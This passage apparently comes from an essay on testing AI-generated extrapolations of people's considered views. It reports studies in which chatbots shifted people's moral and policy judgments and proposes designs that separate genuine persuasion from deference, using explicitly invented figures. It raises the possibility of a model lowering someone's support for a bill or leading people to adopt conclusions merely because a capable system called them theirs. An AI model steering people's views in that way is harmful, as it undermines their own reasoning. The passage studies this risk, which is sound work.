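The gaps shrank by about 40 and 25 per cent but remained substantial. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments and weren't just complying. That is plausible, but participants judged the same dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their earlier judgments.

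In the second experiment, 274 Americans were assigned to one of the chatbots or to none, then gave their views on 11 policies. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological inclination, and a statistical analysis linked that rise to lower support for most of the policies, including legal assisted dying. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. If the link is causal, a model could lower Ana's support for the bill by discussing other dilemmas with her.

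Neither experiment told people that the arguments were their own future views. Choice-blindness research suggests that doing so could add to the effect. In two experiments with 140 and 232 participants, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). Those who accepted the false answers tended to shift their views towards them, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger when the researchers had also asked them for supporting arguments. Asking Ben to explain why an extrapolation fits him may therefore move his views towards it.

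It is safest not to show people their extrapolation until they have given their final views, as in before-and-after scoring. If they must read it first, the tester can measure its influence by randomly giving some people their own extrapolation and others somebody else's, and telling both groups that the text may not be theirs. If people move an average of 1.5 points towards their own extrapolation and 1.2 towards another person's, then 1.2 of the 1.5 points came from reading a persuasive text, and only 0.3 depended on whose it was. The tester should tell people afterwards which text they read, though that may not undo the change.

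### Persuasion and deference

However, it would be odd to treat all persuasion as contamination, because reflection consists largely of considering arguments and being persuaded by the good ones. If Dina reads an argument she had never thought of, weighs it and changes her mind, she has done what the extrapolation predicted, and it hardly matters that the argument came from a model.

This reply works if the reasons changed her mind. In a case of *deference*, she adopts the conclusion because a capable system has told her that it is hers. Tamura and colleagues discuss an intermediate case, in which people check a model's answer for obvious mistakes and accept it if it seems good enough. A lasting change isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to one of two opposed chatbots, and both groups' changes lasted.

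A tester can learn more by giving similar people different parts of the extrapolation. The invented figures below show, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far readers might move towards the extrapolation's conclusion.

| What people read | If reasons persuade them | If they defer |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion alone, as what they would come to think | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| The reasons alone, with no mention of a model or of the reader | 1.4 | 0.3 |
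| The conclusion with irrelevant reasons | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| The conclusion with its real reasons | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The usual procedure gives only the last row, where the two kinds of reader look alike. The tester can also ask people to apply the reason to a new case, such as a proposal that hospitals need an outside opinion before ending a disabled patient's treatment, and then show them the best reply to it. Someone who has understood the reason should be able to say where it applies and what would defeat it. (People often hold their original opinions without being able to do this, so the tester should compare their answers with how well they defend those.)

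Good reasons can still lead people to different conclusions. Suppose the tester gives half of a group of people like Dina her extrapolation, and gives the other half an equally careful case for a different conclusion. If people in both halves adopt what they read for the reasons given, they have reflected rather than merely deferred. But Dina could then have endorsed a different conclusion, so her endorsement can't show that the one in her extrapolation was hers before she read it.
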